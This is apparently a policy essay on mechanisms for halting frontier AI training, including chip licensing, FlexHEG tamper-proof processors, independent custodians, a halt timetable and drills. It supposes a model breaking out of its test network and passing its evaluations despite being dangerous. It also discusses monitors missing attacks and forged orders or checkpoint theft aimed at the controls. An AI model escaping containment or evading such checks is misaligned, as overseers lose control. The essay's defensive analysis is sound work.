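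Under offline licensing, an authority signs a licence for a certain number of operations, and the chip counts them and stops when they run out. Staff can carry in the next licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later through firmware. An accelerator with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day at 40 percent utilisation. If each licence covered that amount, refusing to renew it would stop a run within about a day.

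The Pause Button proposes halting training runs based on their size and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling. The 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would reach that in less than three days. The plan would therefore pause all frontier training, so nobody would have to judge whether a particular model was dangerous. It would also stop many harmless runs.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a supervising processor called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed case with one of these processors, which would control the data going in and out. The processor could refuse any operation that took a model past a limit, or block further training until the model had passed an agreed test. It would accept new rules only if enough of the authorised parties signed them, such as three out of five. If someone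 tried to open the case, the accelerator would erase its keys and permanently disable itself by blowing microscopic fuses.

The same voting rule could govern permission to run. If the chips needed fresh approval from three of five parties, stopping them would take three refusals, so no single corrupt or careless party could stop a run or keep one going. If each party independently refused by mistake 5 percent of the time, three or more would refuse at once about 0.1 percent of the time. If the chips needed four approvals, two refusals would stop them, and mistaken stops would rise to about 2.3 percent.

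FlexHEG is poorly suited to emergencies and better at enforcing rules that everyone has agreed on beforehand. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need an update every three months, so a 90-day run could finish between updates. They mention shorter intervals, but these would burden operators more. To prevent ever harsher rules, they would also let chips return to a basic set of rules that limits only the size of a cluster. Serving a finished model may take only four servers, so a small cluster could keep doing it under those rules. They also say that governments should not be able to intervene in particular chips case by case, which halting one company's run would require.

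The hardware also needs a lot of work. IBM sells security processors in sealed cases certified to the highest American standard, but they give off far less heat than AI accelerators. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt accelerator under two centimetres of copper would reach 62°C, which is acceptable. Nvidia's newest racks draw about 3 kilowatts per accelerator, counting everything else in the rack, so a plain copper case probably wouldn't keep those accelerators cool enough. Encrypting all the traffic between chips might also use 3 percent of their computing power.

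The 2025 version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, makes permanent disablement optional, which would make false alarms cheaper. If accelerators cost $30,000 each and 100 out of 100,000 tamper-detecting cases gave false alarms, self-destruction would waste $3 million of hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider adding hardware to existing accelerators or changing only their firmware or software. Such changes could come sooner but would be less secure. Barnett and colleagues give such controls a low rating, so the Pause Button paper's estimate of a year for firmware licences may be optimistic.

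### A custodian with its own controls

An independent custodian could work with today's chips. It would sign an agreement with the developer and the operator that could be changed only with all three signatures, so the other two couldn't quietly waive it. The developer would direct the training and the operator would maintain the machines. The custodian would control the outside connection, the fast links between servers and the storage for checkpoints. A separate organisation would hold the key to the stored checkpoints, so the custodian couldn't read or sell them.

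No frontier developer is publicly known to have such an agreement. Someone would have to set up the custodian, install its switches and meters, and hire staff for every site. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so three posts would take 15. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, about a ninth of one day's rent under the first terms of SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

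Who funds the custodians matters more than how much funding they get, because developers that paid their own custodians would probably favour lenient ones, just as they would favour lenient operators. A levy on all large developers would avoid this problem but would need a law.

### One halt from warning to restart

Suppose a developer is on day 60 of a 90-day training run on 100,000 accelerators. Under the agreement, training must pause if the model breaks out of its test network in more than one of 20 attempts. At 10:00 on a Monday, the latest checkpoint breaks out three times in a sealed test.

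| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Basis for the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Custodian receives the result and blocks large outgoing transfers | Monday, 10:05 | Blocking takes seconds; the staff's reaction time is an assumption |
| Confirmation | Two of three evaluators on call | 11:00 | Assumption |
| Order | Custodian's duty officer | 11:10 | Assumption |
| Stop | Operator pauses the run, or the custodian cuts the fast links | 11:15 | A pause takes seconds to minutes; training stops about a second after the links are off |
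| Saving the checkpoint | Training software, to the custodian's storage | 11:25 | Estimate from the checkpoint's size |
| Notice to other operators | Custodian | 12:25 | Assumption |
| First review | Five independent reviewers | Tuesday, 11:15 | Assumption |
| Full review | The same reviewers, with new tests | The next Monday, 11:15 | Assumption |
| Restart or extension | Reviewers, for up to 30 days in total; after that, a court | Restart within a day of the decision | Assumption |

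The evaluators come from a government safety institute, a nonprofit and the developer. They check that the test ran properly on the right checkpoint and that the result crossed the agreed limit, but they don't decide whether the model is dangerous. An hour should be enough, because the signed report identifies both the test program and the checkpoint. If fewer than two evaluators respond by 11:00, the run pauses anyway, since otherwise it could continue just because they hadn't answered.

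The operator pauses the run between training steps while the accelerators still hold the model in memory. Saving 14 terabytes in ten minutes requires about 23 gigabytes a second, or less than 2 megabytes a second from each of 12,500 eight-GPU servers. If the developer's software refuses to pause, the custodian cuts the fast links and the run loses any progress since its last hourly checkpoint. The custodian then watches the power meters to check that training has stopped.

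Other operators learn from the notice which developer is under a halt and what size of job to refuse. The developer shouldn't have a usable checkpoint, so the notice mainly guards against a leaked copy or an attempt to start again. Other operators are required to follow it only if a law or an earlier agreement binds them.

If the reviewers haven't decided by Tuesday's deadline, the run restarts, so nobody can turn a one-day pause into a long halt by doing nothing. Any time the developer spends withholding evidence doesn't count toward the deadline. If the reviewers find that someone set up the test network incorrectly, the developer loses about a day. If new tests confirm the escapes, the reviewers could extend the halt while the developer fixes the problem, then allow a restart with a test every two days.

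The evidence needed should rise with the length of the halt. At the rent in SpaceX's first terms, and with $10 billion of averted harm as in the earlier illustration, the required certainty is

- for one day: $41 million ÷ ($41 million + $10 billion) ≈ 0.4 percent
- for 30 days: $1.23 billion ÷ ($1.23 billion + $10 billion) ≈ 11 percent

These figures leave out the value of the developer's lost lead and assume that the halt lasts long enough to prevent the harm. They still show why a single failed test could justify a day's pause but not a month's.

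The timetable is demanding but plausible. Amazon issued its notice about Fable 5 about four hours after the Commerce Department's letter, apparently without a rehearsed procedure.

The warning is the weakest step, because a dangerous model may pass its tests. Automatic monitoring is only a partial remedy. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, and caught only eight in all ten. The custodian should therefore also accept warnings from evaluators inside the company and from the developer's own staff.

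### Could a government or a rival misuse the controls?

A government that could switch off most of the world's AI computers might punish its critics, or keep the power long after an emergency. Petrie and colleagues reply that FlexHEGs would be in data centers rather than personal devices, and that governments already have cruder options. A government could, for example, let only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and require those companies to monitor their customers. This is true, but officials may be more tempted to use an easy, precise control than a crude one.

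Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties approve each enforcement action. This protects developers only if those parties are free to refuse. Five American agencies and companies might all give in to pressure from the same president. An international group would be harder for one government to control but probably slower, and few governments would let foreigners veto decisions about national security. A domestic panel is probably enough for a one-day pause that ends automatically, but permanent control over every AI chip would need much stronger protection.

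Rivals are easier to exclude. Under the agreement, an operator such as SpaceX could raise an alarm about Anthropic's run, but it could not vote on the halt or see the test results. The custodian would record who raised each alarm, so it would be obvious if a company repeatedly raised false ones.

A government could keep a dangerous run going at an ordinary data center just by persuading the people who control the switch to do nothing. Chips that need regular approval to keep running are safer in this respect, because the government would have to persuade enough of the key-holders to keep signing.

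### Would the controls attract attackers?

A hostile state could use a forged order to delay a rival country's AI project. The custodian should therefore keep its controls off the internet and require two people to carry out an order. The controls should also be on separate machines from the cluster, to guard against interference by the model. A forged order that still got through would cause a reversible pause, which the first review would end within a day.

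An attack on chips could do more damage, because someone might set off the self-destruct mechanism in thousands of accelerators at once or delete the keys that sign new approvals. Petrie and colleagues list both among the dangers that a finished design must withstand. Their suggestions include three supervising processors from different manufacturers, which would decide by majority vote, and a one-way connection that brings approvals in but lets no data out.

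Stored checkpoints are probably the most attractive target. If the key were split between several organisations, breaking into one would not be enough.

### Would developers move to their own sites or abroad?

If the rules covered only rented machines, developers would have another reason to build their own data centers. A law should therefore apply to any site above a certain size, whoever owns it. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* suggests using applications for large grid connections as a check. Applicants could be required to disclose whether the site will train frontier models, who its main customers are and whether it has an emergency shutdown. A site that generates all its own power would avoid this check, though it might still need other permits.

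Large sites are hard to hide, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute can be withheld, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. The harder problem is a country that knows about a site and welcomes it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes chips that could shut off outside approved locations and connect only to other chips on a fixed list. But such chips would have to replace or outnumber the millions already in use, which would take years.

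*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of agreements between countries. It argues that chip licensing would make cooperation more attractive by increasing each country's confidence that the others were complying. Fewer countries might then be willing to host a developer avoiding a halt, but the main chip-making countries would first have to agree on the licensing.

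Better training methods could weaken all of these controls. The Pause Button paper cites DeepMind work that trained models across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication and comparable results. A run that once needed links of 1,000 gigabits a second might now need only 10. Another reader of *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centers does little to stop progress in algorithms. A custodian is therefore most useful while frontier training still needs a few enormous sites. Barnett and colleagues similarly want governments to start tracking chips soon because delay will make the job harder.

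### What if the halt was a mistake?

Short deadlines limit the damage from mistakenly halting a training run. Three mistaken one-day halts in 90 days would delay the run by about 3 percent and waste roughly $123 million in rent. Legal protection should cover the operator and custodian if they followed the procedure, but not if they skipped the confirmation or ignored the reviewers.

A halt of a deployed model should stop as little as possible. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block a single request, session or AI agent, or a company's whole account, according to Axios. MuleSoft's customers control this switch, but a custodian could offer a similar range of options.

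*Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests that important services prepare narrower AI systems or non-AI methods to use after a shutdown. For example, a hospital could fall back on an older model, but it would have to test that model beforehand and keep some staff who could work without AI.

### What could drills and audits show in advance?

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. It compares this to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Stopping every service at once seems needlessly disruptive, but stopping one training run wastes little computing time. With 100,000 accelerators, a five-minute pause uses about 8,300 accelerator-hours. Even if restarting took another hour, the drill would waste less than 5 percent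 of the accelerator-hours lost in a full idle day.

Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how the company prepared its data centers for a sudden loss of power. The shutdown tools also shut down the services that controlled them, and some other services kept running with nothing to stop them. Meta also had to prevent loops in which a service could not start unless it was already running. A custodian whose controls depended on the cluster's own power or software could have the same problems.

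The custodian should also rehearse the steps after the stop. It could send a second operator a disguised piece of the paused run to test whether the operator recognised it. It could also ask a team of hackers to try to get a checkpoint out of the building or deliver a forged order.

Rare drills alone are weak evidence of reliability. With two drills a year for five years, a switch that failed one time in four would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. Frequent tests of the separate parts would help. An hourly test message would check messaging 8,760 times a year, but it would not test the breaker.

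Auditors could look for signs that the custodian was slowly losing control. They could count how many warnings led to a pause, read the reasons for every exception, and check whether the custodian's own staff still operated the switches or had left that to the developer's engineers. Publishing the results would make it harder for all three parties to let the arrangement lapse.

The decision itself is harder to rehearse. A drill would test whether the evaluators were willing to confirm a warning if they didn't know it was fake. But the reviewers would soon learn that it was fake, so no drill could test whether they would keep a real run stopped for a month while the developer lost more than a billion dollars and the government demanded a restart.
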